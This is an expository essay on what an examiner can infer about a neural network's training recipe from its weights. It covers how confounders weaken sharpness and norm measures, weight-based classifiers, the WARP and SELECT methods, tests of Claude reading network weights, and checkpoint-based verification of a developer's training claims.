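An examiner who knows the learning rate can improve on the 33% estimate. Suppose that half of the noisy-label models also used the small rate, and that it did not affect their readings. Among models trained at the ordinary rate, 80 with noisy labels and 40 with clean labels give a sharp reading, so the probability that a model with a sharp reading had noisy labels is again 67%. Among models trained at the small rate, the figures are 80 and 280, and the probability is 22%. It was 20% before any measurement, so a sharp reading at the small rate provides almost no evidence of noisy labels.

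An examiner whose reference models all used the ordinary rate would report 67% for every sharp model. Training more reference models of the same kind would make that figure more precise but not more accurate.

Grid studies, in which researchers train a network for every combination of several settings, provide the best evidence of how strong real confounders are. Most of these studies test whether a measure predicts the generalisation gap, so an examiner has to reinterpret their results before using them to infer how a model was trained.

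### Changing one setting at a time

For each of seven hyperparameters, Jiang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each generalisation measure and the generalisation gap within groups of three networks that differed only in that hyperparameter, then averaged over the groups. They also calculated how well the hyperparameter itself predicted the gap, assuming, for example, that a larger learning rate gives a smaller gap.

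The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last is calculated from those two. The measure is an adaptive form of worst-case sharpness.

| Setting that changed | Correlation of sharpness with the gap | Correlation of the setting with the gap | Pairs in which sharpness followed the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.909 | At least 87% |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.733 | At least 75% |
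| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.735 | At least 74% |
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.652 | At least 61% |
| Dropout | 0.148 | 0.969 | At least 56% |

For the learning rate, a correlation of 0.762 means that sharpness and the gap put about 88% of pairs in the same order. The learning rate and the gap agreed on about 87%. Sharpness and the learning rate can disagree only where one of them disagrees with the gap, which happens in at most 12% + 13% = 25% of pairs. In the other 75% or more, the network with the larger learning rate was the flatter one. (For width and the choice of optimiser, the correlations are too weak to give a useful minimum.)

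A sharpness measure that correlates with learning rate can help an examiner compare two networks that differ only in learning rate. But the same measure correlates even more strongly with depth, and about as strongly with weight decay. If one network is flatter than another, its developer may have used a larger learning rate, stronger weight decay or more layers. The examiner can count the layers but usually knows neither the learning rate nor the weight decay.

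Jiang and colleagues also calculated how much a measure reveals about the generalisation gap once some of the settings are known. One of their measures, the spectral bound, depends on how much each layer can stretch its input. When they controlled for any one setting other than depth, the bound removed between 20% and 28% of the uncertainty about which of two networks had the larger gap. When they controlled for depth, it removed only 8%. Much of the bound's apparent information about generalisation was therefore information about depth.

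An examiner could run the same calculation with label noise in place of the gap to measure how much sharpness reveals about the labels once the learning rate and depth are known. This would require a grid that varies label noise as well as the hyperparameters.

The point at which training stops can also confound the inference. Jiang and colleagues trained every network until its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01, because otherwise the loss alone could predict the generalisation gap. Even the small differences in loss that remained had an average correlation of 0.147 with the gap. Developers can stop training at any loss, so an examiner who has the training data should compare a model only with reference models that have a similar training loss.

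### Failures that an average can hide

Averaging over many groups can hide a setting for which a measure fails completely. Suppose a developer might have made any of ten changes to a recipe, and a measure orders the networks correctly for nine of them and incorrectly every time for the tenth. The measure is right 90% of the time on average, but that average doesn't help an examiner whose case depends on the tenth change.

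Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) showed that how reliable generalisation measures appear can depend strongly on experimental conditions. They examined the whole spread of errors across changes of settings instead of a single average. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to three kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. It defined the generalisation gap as the difference between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on deliberately corrupted test images.

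They compared pairs of configurations that differed in one hyperparameter and recorded how often a measure ranked the two differently from the generalisation gap. An error of 0 means the rankings always agreed, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. In their main example, the Network in Network architecture, many measures had an average error close to 0.5 or above it when the learning rate changed. A wider range of measures, including several based on sharpness, had lower errors when weight decay changed.

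A measure with a high error in this test can still reveal the learning rate. Suppose sharpness falls every time the learning rate rises, while the gap on corrupted images rises in half of the pairs and falls in the other half. Sharpness would then have an error of 0.5, but it could still be used to order the learning rates perfectly. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuned CLIP models, where a larger learning rate lowered sharpness but led to more mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of picture. Finding out whether a measure reveals the learning rate would require repeating the test with the learning rate in place of the gap.

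Nakai and colleagues' results for learning rate also look very different from those of Jiang and colleagues, who based their networks on the same Network in Network design. The corrupted images or the length of training may explain the difference. Nakai and colleagues trained every network for 100 passes through the data, so changing the learning rate could also change how far training got. The measured effect of the learning rate can therefore differ between a grid that fixes the number of passes and one that fixes the final loss.

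Some measures worked for only one architecture. Calibration measures compare a network's confidence with how often it is right. Their average correlation with the gap on corrupted images was 0.355 for Network in Network, but 0.092 for a ResNet and 0.044 for a simple three-layer network. Someone who had studied only Network in Network would have greatly overestimated how well these measures work on the other two.

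### Mixing networks of different designs

An examiner with few reference models of the right architecture may want to add models of other architectures. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this pooling when a sharpness measure and a complexity measure are used together.

Their most successful kind of sharpness is the average rise in loss after adding large random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of half that weight's size. They paired it with several complexity measures, two of which are enough to show the problem. The parameter norm is the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + w₂² + …). The function norm is the overall size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of images, after subtracting each image's average score.

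Cheng and colleagues considered only pairs in which one network was lower on both measures, and counted how often that network nevertheless had the larger generalisation gap. The table gives these error rates for networks trained with SGD. The first five rows are for CIFAR-10.

| Networks | Sharpness with parameter norm | Sharpness with function norm |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13 | 6.0% | 2.8% |
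| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13 without batch normalisation | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| All four designs together | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 40.0% | 31.3% |
| All five designs above, plus WideResNet with batch normalisation | 30.7% | 2.7% |

With the parameter norm, the error rate was at most 6% within each of the first four designs but almost 30% when they were pooled. The likely reason is that batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights before it, so the norm means something different in networks with and without it. When Cheng and colleagues pooled only the three designs that used batch normalisation, across both datasets, the error rate was 9.2%.

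The function norm avoids this problem because it depends only on the network's outputs. But its low pooled error rates can mislead in the opposite direction. For the WideResNet without batch normalisation, sharpness and the function norm failed in 31.3% of pairs, and pooling hid this almost completely. Most pairs in a pool come from different designs or datasets, which may be much easier to tell apart than networks of one design. A method for detecting noisy labels could likewise do well on a mixed collection by picking up differences in design.

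Mixing optimisers harmed predictions of the exact generalisation gap more than it harmed the ranking of networks. When Cheng and colleagues added networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, to the four CIFAR-10 designs, the error rate for ranking by the function norm rose from 2.1% to 6.6%, while the R² of a straight-line formula for the gap fell from 0.88 to 0.32. An examiner could not rely on such a formula, fitted to SGD networks, for a model whose optimiser is unknown.

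The size of the noise used to measure sharpness also matters. For ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, the error rate with the parameter norm was 49.5% when sharpness was measured by the ordinary trace, adjusted for the size of the weights, and 3.4% when it was measured with the large noise. Architecture may therefore confound one definition of sharpness much more than another.

### Large changes in a measure with little change in performance

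Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many generalisation measures are fragile, because small changes in training can change them enormously while barely affecting a network's test error. One of their main examples is the path norm.

A path runs from an input to an output through one unit in each layer. To calculate the path norm, one multiplies the weights along every path, squares each product, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Suppose a network has one input, one output and two hidden units. The weights into the units are 2 and 1, and the weights out of them are 3 and 1. The products along the two paths are 6 and 1, so the path norm is √(36 + 1), or about 6.1. In a large network, squaring every weight and feeding in an input of all ones gives the sum without listing every path.

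Rescaling one layer against the next does not change the path norm, because the products of the weights along each path stay the same. Researchers therefore often regard it as the strongest measure based on weight size. Zhang and Louis also divide the sum over paths by the number of training examples before taking the root.

They trained ResNet-50 networks on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with between 100 and 50,000 training images.

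| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm | Change as the training set grew |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | About 100,000 with the smallest training sets | Fell steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | About 0.1 | Changed direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | Between 100,000 and 1,000,000 at its highest | Fell about ten-thousandfold |

Switching from SGD to Adam at the same learning rate reduced the path norm roughly a millionfold, while test error stayed about the same. Reducing Adam's learning rate to 0.001 brought the path norm back up. A value of 100,000 could therefore come from either optimiser, and an examiner would need to know the learning rate to tell which.

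Dividing by the number of examples accounts for a factor of only about 22 (the square root of 500) in the ten-thousandfold fall, so using more data does not explain it alone. Zhang and Louis suggest that the optimiser and learning rate determine which kind of solution training favours, which in turn determines how the norm changes with more data. In linear regression, where they can calculate the effect, the same norm can either keep changing or level off as data is added, depending on the solution favoured.

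The length of training also matters. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm rose from about 0.01 to about 1 over training, and it was still rising after the network had classified every training image correctly. With SGD, the path norm slowly declined after that point. A plausible cause is that Adam enlarges the network's scores faster late in training.

The learning rate can change whether the path norm rises or falls with wrong labels. When Zhang and Louis trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as they corrupted more labels. At a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose. A higher path norm is therefore evidence of clean labels at 0.001 and of wrong labels at 0.1. This is more troubling than the invented example at the start, where the learning rate only weakened the evidence for noisy labels.

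### A measure that barely responds to the dataset

Other measures vary less with the optimiser but also reveal less about the data. One of them comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a network whose weights contain random noise. With ‖w‖ for the length of the weights, n for the number of training examples, σ for the amount of noise and δ for the permitted chance that the bound fails, the measure is

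√[‖w‖² / (4σ²) + log(n/δ) + 10] / √n

Jiang and colleagues set σ to the largest noise that keeps the training error at or below 10%, so a flatter network has a larger σ and a lower value of the measure. If the weights have length 100, σ is 0.1 and there are 10,000 examples, the first term is 250,000. The other terms are tiny by comparison, so the measure is about 5. Halving σ would raise it to about 10.

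Zhang and Louis calculated this measure for ResNet-50 networks trained on three datasets of increasing difficulty: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error differed clearly between the datasets, but the measure was nearly the same for all three at each training set size. This held for both Adam and SGD with momentum.

In the terms of Bayes' rule, if a value m is equally likely under two datasets, then

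P(CIFAR-10 | m) / P(MNIST | m) = P(CIFAR-10) / P(MNIST)

The examiner's odds are the same after the measurement as before, so the examiner cannot use the PAC-Bayes measure to identify the dataset under those conditions. Other measurements of the same weights might still work. Eilertsen and colleagues, for example, could usually predict a network's dataset from its weights.

A bound that Lotfi and colleagues proposed in 2022 has a similar limitation. One of its terms is supposed to reflect the complexity of what the network learned, but Zhang and Louis found that this term barely changed as they added training images. An examiner could not use the term to estimate how much training data a developer had.

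One measure did put the three datasets in the right order and closely followed the test error. It is based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels. But it is calculated from the architecture and the training data, not the trained weights, so an examiner who could calculate it would already have the data in question.

### Different training schedules, same predictions

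Zhang and Louis also prove that two training runs can produce networks that make identical predictions at every step but have weight vectors of very different lengths. The proof applies to scale-invariant networks, whose outputs stay the same when every weight is multiplied by the same positive number. Normalisation layers make many modern networks effectively scale-invariant.

In such a network, the gradient shrinks as the weights grow. If all the weights are c times as large, each has to move c times as far to have the same effect on the outputs, so the gradient is 1/c as large. The proof covers training with momentum, but the argument takes only a few lines if there is no momentum.

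One developer uses a constant learning rate η and weight decay λ. With g for the gradient, each step is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · g(w)

A second developer starts from the same weights and wants to have weights v that are cᵗ times as large as the first developer's after step t. Multiplying the first developer's step by cᵗ, and allowing for the gentler slope, gives

v ← c(1 − ηλ)v − c²ᵗ⁻¹η · g(v)

This is an ordinary training update whose learning rate grows by a factor of c² each step. If c is 1/(1 − ηλ), the coefficient of v is 1, so the second developer uses no weight decay. Values of c between 1 and 1/(1 − ηλ) correspond to weaker weight decay.

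Suppose the first developer uses a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005. After 40,000 steps, the two networks give the same output for every input, but the second developer's learning rate has reached about 5.5 and the second network's weights are about 7.4 times as large as the first's. Any measure that multiplies ten such weights together is about 490 million times as large for the second network, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 55 times smaller.

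No test of the outputs could distinguish the two schedules, so the norm of the weights is useful evidence. Adaptive sharpness is the same for both networks, so it can't distinguish the schedules either.

The same scaling rule limits this clue. Suppose a third developer starts with weights 7.4 times as large as the first developer's, and uses a constant learning rate of about 5.5 and weight decay 55 times weaker than the first's. The third developer's weights then stay 7.4 times as large as the first's at every step. After 40,000 steps, the third developer has exactly the same weights as the second, although the second used a growing learning rate and no weight decay.

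No analysis of those weights could reveal which recipe produced them. The examiner could only argue that developers rarely start with such large weights. That argument relies on how common each recipe is, which is the P(recipe) term in Bayes' rule.

### When fragility helps the examiner

Sensitivity to the optimiser is a defect in a measure meant to predict generalisation, but an examiner may be able to use it as a clue to the training procedure. Zhang and Louis consider the objection that a good measure should respond to the optimiser, since different optimisers can lead to different solutions. They reply that the measure should change if and only if the network's predictions change. For the examiner, a trace of the optimiser would be useful even if the predictions were identical.

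Their fragility score is useful for this purpose too. They trained networks with seven learning rates, two optimisers and two stopping rules, using eight random seeds for each combination. They took pairs of runs with nearly equal test error and calculated the factor by which a measure typically differed between them. Comparing this factor for runs with different settings with the factor for runs that differed only in seed shows how much of the variation comes from the settings.

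Suppose a measure typically changes 100-fold between settings but only twofold between seeds. It varies 50 times more than chance would explain, so it must carry information about the settings that the test error does not provide. Path norms and the standard PAC-Bayes measures scored high. The number of weights scored zero because the learning rate and optimiser do not change it.

A high score does not show which of the three settings caused the variation, because all three contribute. For example, Zhang and Louis calculated the PAC-Bayes measure for networks trained on 10,000 images with different shares of wrong labels.

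| Optimiser and learning rate | PAC-Bayes measure as the share of wrong labels changed |
|---|---|
| Adam, 0.01 | Rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 |
| Adam, 0.001 | Around 8, in a shallow U-shape |
| SGD, 0.01 | Between about 12 and 13 |

These ranges do not overlap. If an examiner knew that a developer had used one of these three recipes with 10,000 images, a value of 12.5 would point to SGD, however many labels were wrong. But a value of 4.7 suggests many wrong labels only if the examiner already knows that the network was trained with Adam at 0.01. With SGD, the examiner could learn almost nothing about the labels from the measure.

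A real developer could have used many other learning rates, some of which would presumably produce scores in the gaps between these ranges. The measure also depends directly on the number of training examples. An SGD network trained on 90,000 images instead of 10,000 would score about 4.2 if its weights and noise tolerance were unchanged, and the examiner would mistake it for one trained with Adam.

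### Flat networks that learned different things

Sharpness can also relate differently to generalisation in two very similar architectures. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and found that the link between flatness and generalisation depends on both the data and the architecture. In some cases, all the flattest networks that fit the training data generalise well. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and training methods that seek flatness produce networks that generalise badly.

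In other cases, such bad networks exist, but the same training methods still find good ones. Two networks can then fit the same training data and be equally flat even though only one has learned a rule that works on new examples, so an examiner who measured only sharpness could not tell them apart.

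## What can be recovered by analysing the weights directly

Sharpness reduces a whole network to one number, so very different training procedures can give the same value. An examiner can instead study the weights directly. If that reveals much more about how the network was trained, the measures were the main obstacle, but if it leaves the same questions unanswered, the finished network may not contain the information.

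The weights sometimes can't reveal how a model was trained, because two developers can follow different recipes and end with exactly the same weights, as in the comparison of training schedules. Ordinary training runs rarely produce identical weights, so experiments are needed to find out how much an examiner can usually recover.

### The spectrum of a weight matrix

An examiner can start with each layer separately, arranging its weights as a matrix W with N rows and calculating the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N. These eigenvalues, called the layer's spectrum, show how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. Unlike the Hessian, WᵀW/N depends only on the weights.

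Martin and Mahoney's approach is to fit a power law to the largest eigenvalues. It assumes that the density of eigenvalues of size λ falls in proportion to λ^(−α). To estimate the exponent α, the examiner picks a cut-off λ_min, takes the n eigenvalues at or above it, and calculates

α = 1 + n / Σᵢ ln(λᵢ / λ_min)

With a cut-off of 1, the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 give an exponent of 1.72, while 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 and 4 give 2.44. A smaller exponent means very large eigenvalues are more common. The standard error of an exponent α estimated from n eigenvalues is about (α − 1)/√n, which is about 0.2 for an exponent of 3 and 100 eigenvalues.

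*Self-Supervised Representation Learning on Neural Network Weights for Model Characteristic Prediction* (Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth, 2021) reports that Martin and Mahoney related these spectra to accuracy. Ahmed says that WeightWatcher, a tool that uses spectra, predicts trends in generalisation without training or test data. Both findings are about how well a network performs. To infer an optimiser or a learning rate from a spectrum, an examiner would still need reference models that differ in that setting.

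One advantage of the exponent over ordinary sharpness is that rescaling a whole layer doesn't change it, provided the cut-off is rescaled to match, because multiplying a layer by c multiplies all its eigenvalues by c². Rescaling hidden units by different factors can still change it. The drawback is that two networks whose weights differ only by an overall factor have the same exponent, even when that factor results from the training schedule.

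### Reading slices of weights

Eilertsen and colleagues let a neural network learn which features of a model's weights to use. Given all the weights, it predicted every property they tested fairly accurately except batch size. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for the dataset, 33% for the optimiser, 50% for image augmentation, and 25% each for the activation function, the method of setting the starting weights, and the batch size.

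Eilertsen and colleagues then gave other classifiers only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, taken from a random position. These classifiers did well compared with those that read every weight, though they also had more networks to learn from. When the researchers varied the length of the slice from 100 to 20,000 weights, each doubling raised accuracy by about the same amount.

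A much simpler method used a linear formula to combine 480 statistics, such as the mean, the variance and several percentiles of each type of weight in each layer. It was not far behind the neural network at identifying the dataset, the optimiser and the activation function. It performed worse when the researchers calculated the statistics over all the weights at once. Summarising the weights therefore loses a great deal of information when one summary covers the whole network, but much less when each layer is summarised separately.

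The linear formula also shows which statistics were most useful for identifying each property. For the dataset, they described differences between neighbouring weights in the first layer's filters, which determine how strongly that layer responds to edges in an image. For the optimiser, they came mostly from the convolutional layers' biases (numbers that a layer adds to its output). For the activation function, they came from the running averages that batch normalisation stores in the later layers.

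The method of setting the starting weights was the easiest property to identify from a slice, so training had not erased the evidence of it. But the options tested made this easy. One set every weight to 0.1, and another drew weights at random with a standard deviation of 1. The other two adjust the spread to the size of the layer, giving a standard deviation of about 0.1 for a layer with 128 inputs and 64 outputs. A tenfold difference in the starting weights is easy to detect, and few developers would choose the larger value today.

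Batch size was probably hard to identify because the learning rate also varied, and training noise depends on both. MD tree did better on batch size, but its task was easier and no other optimiser setting varied.

### Learned summaries, and the problem of shared starting weights

Schürholt and colleagues trained an encoder network to compress other networks' weights into short lists of numbers, and a decoder network to rebuild the weights from those lists. They also trained the encoder to give similar lists to copies of the same network that had their hidden units reordered or some of their weights erased. Without the reordering, the method soon began to fail on new networks. A linear formula predicted training properties from the encoder's lists.

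The table shows their results for a collection of small CIFAR-10 networks, each with 4,970 weights. The first four rows give R², and the last three give accuracy.

| Property | Raw weights | Layer statistics | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Dropout | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Share of the training data used | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
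| Activation function | 88.3% | 80.3% | 90.0% |
| Method of setting starting weights | 93.5% | 73.3% | 82.6% |
| Optimiser | 74.0% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

With an R² of 0.45, the typical error in predicting the learning rate is still √(1 − 0.45), or 74%, of what it would be if the examiner always answered with the average. For the share of training data, the typical error is 80% of that baseline. Even so, the training-data result is direct evidence that the weights carry some information about how much data a developer used, which was barely detectable from the raw weights and layer statistics.

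The high accuracy in predicting how the starting weights were set depends on every network in the collection having the same random seed. Two networks that used the same method therefore began with identical weights, and a predictor could succeed by recognising those particular numbers. Schürholt and colleagues tested this with new collections of networks trained on handwritten digits. Predictions from the raw weights were 87.7% accurate when one fixed seed was used throughout, but only 38.3% accurate when each configuration had its own random seed. The same change reduced accuracy from 75.4% to 48.2% for the learned summary and from 63.3% to 56.1% for layer statistics, which became the most accurate of the three.

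An examiner doesn't know the developer's seed, so the relevant results are those with random seeds. In those results, simple statistics do better than a more elaborate method that can memorise particular starting points.

### Unfamiliar architectures and datasets

Neither study shows that its predictors work on a new kind of network. Eilertsen and colleagues' slice classifiers worked on networks that varied in number of layers, width and filter size. But the test networks came from the same ranges as those used to train the classifiers, and all were plain convolutional networks with six to ten layers. One of these classifiers could be run on a slice of a language model, since it accepts any 5,000 weights, but there is no reason to trust the output.

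Schürholt and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and tested transfer between four image datasets. The transfer results they emphasise are for predicting the generalisation gap, not a training setting. Kendall's correlation between the predicted and true gaps was between 0.35 and 0.56 when the reference and test networks had been trained on the same dataset, and between −0.04 and 0.39 when the datasets differed. For transfer from handwritten digits to CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.02, which means the method put only 51% of pairs of networks in the right order.

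A classifier can also output only the labels it was trained on. Eilertsen and colleagues' dataset classifier has five labels, so it would assign one of them even to a network trained on a different dataset, such as satellite photographs. It needs a way to indicate that none of the labels fits.

### Estimating the mix of data used in fine-tuning

Many developers publish both a base model and a version they fine-tuned from it. An examiner can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights to find the change that fine-tuning made.

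*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the change in a model's weights during fine-tuning to estimate how much of the fine-tuning data came from each of several domains. Suppose a model has two weights. Training on sports articles moves them in the direction (1, 0), and training on business articles moves them in the direction (0, 1). Training on 80% sports and 20% business articles then moves them roughly in the direction (0.8, 0.2). The examiner can measure how far each kind of article would move the model in that direction. The ratio of the two results is 4 to 1, which recovers the 80/20 split.

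Real domains overlap, so business articles can also push the weights partly in the same direction as sports articles. If business articles push in the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead, the same mixture moves the weights towards (0.92, 0.16), and the same calculation gives 57.5% sports and 42.5% business. The examiner has to correct for this overlap.

WARP works in four steps:

1. Mix the base and fine-tuned weights in 15 different proportions, which gives 15 points on the line between them.
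2. At each point, calculate the gradient of the loss on labelled examples from every domain.
3. Measure how far each example would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model, and average the results within each domain.
4. Convert these averages into proportions, using either a fixed formula or a small neural network trained on models whose mixtures are known.

An examiner tests linear connectivity along this same straight line. The loss barrier is only the largest rise in loss along it, whereas WARP keeps 15 values for every domain. Those values contain information about the data that the barrier's height does not.

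Huang and colleagues tested the method on BERT and the smallest version of GPT-2, with 40 known mixtures for each of four text datasets. The "domains" were the classes in each dataset, such as the topics of news articles, and the method estimated the proportion of each class. They scored the estimates by mean absolute error. For example, if the true shares are 50%, 30%, 20% and 0%, and the estimates are 45%, 33%, 17% and 5%, the error is 0.04.

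| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

Membership inference predicts which individual examples a model was trained on. Here, it classified an example as training data if fine-tuning had reduced its loss by enough, then added up the results for each class. WARP's average errors are lower, but membership inference had the lower error for four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-2 on the dataset with ten classes, WARP's best error was 0.063, barely below the 0.069 from guessing that all classes have equal shares.

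Points on the straight line gave better estimates than weights saved during the real fine-tuning run. For GPT-2, the error was 0.104 with the line and 0.121 with the saved weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the real path is noisier. An examiner who has no saved weights can therefore use the line here without losing accuracy.

The fixed formula is less dependable than the trained network. In a test of GPT-2 on news articles, the formula's error was 0.183 after 12 passes through the data and 0.193 after 18, both worse than the 0.179 that guessing equal shares would have given. The trained network's error stayed below 0.179 at every stage, but the network needs reference models. In each round of testing, it learned from 32 models fine-tuned from the same base on known mixtures of the same data, and an examiner would have to produce such models for every new case.

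### Finding text that could replace the training data

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version, but uses it to look for text. Its method, SELECT, searches a large public collection for passages that, if used for training, would have moved the base model's weights towards those of the fine-tuned model.

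Choosing the passages with the strongest individual push works badly because they tend to be nearly identical. SELECT therefore adds one passage at a time, based on the combined push of everything chosen so far. For classification tasks, it labels the passages with the fine-tuned model. To reduce computation, it calculates gradients for the last layer only and compresses each one to 4,096 numbers.

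In the main test, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on 10,000 examples for each of three tasks, then selected 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. They trained new models on these passages and measured how well the new models did the original task.

| Task | Random passages | SELECT | True training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Types of encyclopedia article | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
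| Positive or negative film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The selected text is a useful substitute for the original training data, but it isn't the same data. Morris and colleagues measured how far each selection was in meaning from the true training set. For news topics, the distance was 1.07 with SELECT and 1.11 with random passages. In a separate check, replacing the whole selection with true examples reduced the distance to 0.685. SELECT improved accuracy far more than it improved resemblance to the original data. Different training texts can lead to similar results, just as different training settings can.

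They also applied the method to Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned on web documents. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and is 1 for perfect prediction. For the model with 3 billion weights, SELECT reduced perplexity from 3.31 with random text to 2.30, compared with 2.01 for the true data. For the model with 1 billion weights, the gradients added almost nothing, since SELECT reached 2.61 and choosing passages by their perplexity alone gave 2.63.

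An examiner might try several collections of text and see which produces the best substitute. For all three tasks in the table, the best collection was the one the training data had come from. But for encyclopedia articles, the correct collection gave 60.3% accuracy and general Wikipedia passages gave 59.4%, too small a difference to identify the source. If the true training data appear in the collection, SELECT gets better as their share rises, so it may help to find leaked data.

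### What each method needs

| Method | Needed besides the final weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law exponent | Nothing to calculate it; reference models to interpret it | One number per layer |
| Classifier on raw weights | Thousands of similar networks with known histories | A choice from a fixed list |
| Learned summary | A large collection with the same architecture | Estimates of several settings |
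| WARP | Base weights, a list of domains, labelled examples from the same source; reference models for the better version | Share of each domain |
| SELECT | Base weights, a large collection of text, the optimiser and the length of training | Text with a similar effect |

A wrong guess about the optimiser seems to have a limited effect on SELECT's results. Morris and colleagues tried nine combinations of the optimiser used to train the original model and the one used afterwards, and perplexity stayed between 1.97 and 2.73, compared with at least 3.39 for random text.

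An examiner who has both models can also run them and compare their internal signals, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does. The study averaged the difference between the two models' signals over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. When the researchers added this average to the signals of a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the model began to answer ordinary questions with recipes. The method worked across 33 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights. A language model given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models. But mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, so the method suits narrow fine-tuning better than general fine-tuning.

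### When a correct answer comes from prior knowledge

Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's weights and name the game it had learned to play, so a large language model might seem to remove the need for a reference collection. Ahmed examined a similar claim in the tests of Claude Opus 5.5 described near the start.

Some of Claude's conclusions did follow from the numbers. Batch normalisation keeps a running estimate of how much each signal varies. By default the estimate starts at 1, and each update keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new measurement. After three updates, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value is left, so a signal that hardly varies will have an estimate near 0.729. Claude correctly inferred from such values that a network had trained for about three steps. This method stops working after about 70 updates, because what remains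 of the starting value is then too small to show at the three decimal places Ahmed provided.

Claude also worked out that one network had probably learned from greyscale images. If the red, green and blue inputs are always identical, their first-layer weights receive identical gradients, so the differences between those weights never change. These weights usually start between −0.192 and 0.192, which limits any difference to 0.385. The largest difference Claude found in this network was 0.367. The conclusion was right, but the test is weak, because two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed under the limit, at 0.383 and 0.382. Training had barely moved their first-layer weights.

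Claude was much less reliable at naming the data. It mistook Japanese characters for MNIST digits with at least 80% confidence. Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude described it as a classifier of animal photographs and labelled its output for trees "frog".

The clearest evidence comes from a network whose outputs Ahmed had reordered. CIFAR-10 normally has its four vehicle classes at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, and he moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude grouped those four outputs together, which it could only have done from the weights. But it named them from its prior knowledge of CIFAR-10's standard order, so it labelled automobile and truck as deer and horse. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

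Claude had named every class correctly on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which would have looked like a complete success without the test on the reordered version. An examiner who uses a language model should therefore also test it on reordered labels and obscure datasets. Ahmed gave Claude no tools, so a model that could write code to trace the network's calculations might do better.

### Checking the developer's own records

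All these methods work backwards from a finished model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) instead check whether the developer's account of the training is true. The developer hands over the training data, code, hyperparameters and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). The verifier can then repeat the training between two checkpoints and see whether the result matches.

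Repeating the whole run would cost too much, so Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test. It relies on the fact that a model's loss on an example drops temporarily just after it has trained on that example. For an example d and weights w, they define memorisation as

M(d, w) = average loss on validation examples − loss on d

In experiments with GPT-2 and two Pythia language models, the larger of which has about a billion weights, memorisation of each batch of data was highest at the checkpoint saved immediately after the model trained on it, then gradually declined. A developer who invented checkpoints, or listed data the model was never trained on, would have trouble reproducing this pattern.

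The same effect can reveal that a developer skipped part of the data. The verifier measures how much the model's memorisation of each example rose between two checkpoints, then finds the 10th percentile of that rise among validation examples. Examples the model trained on should seldom fall below that level. If 4% of the supposed training examples do, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the data for that stretch (4% divided by 10%). The true figure will be lower, because a few genuine training examples also fall below the level.

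The gradual decline in memorisation helps to explain why it is so hard to tell from a finished model whether it was trained on a particular example. The evidence is strongest just after the model trains on that example and may have largely faded by release, though earlier checkpoints preserve it.

The two developers whose different schedules ended in identical weights had started from very different weights, so a verifier could tell from the first checkpoint, though not from the final weights, which recipe produced the model.

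A dishonest developer could still try to fake a training history, for example by choosing "random" starting weights that are already close to the final ones. Choi and colleagues counter this by having the developer commit in advance to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run. However, they have not been proven secure, would probably miss a dataset that differs from the stated one in only a few examples, and require the developer to show the verifier everything.
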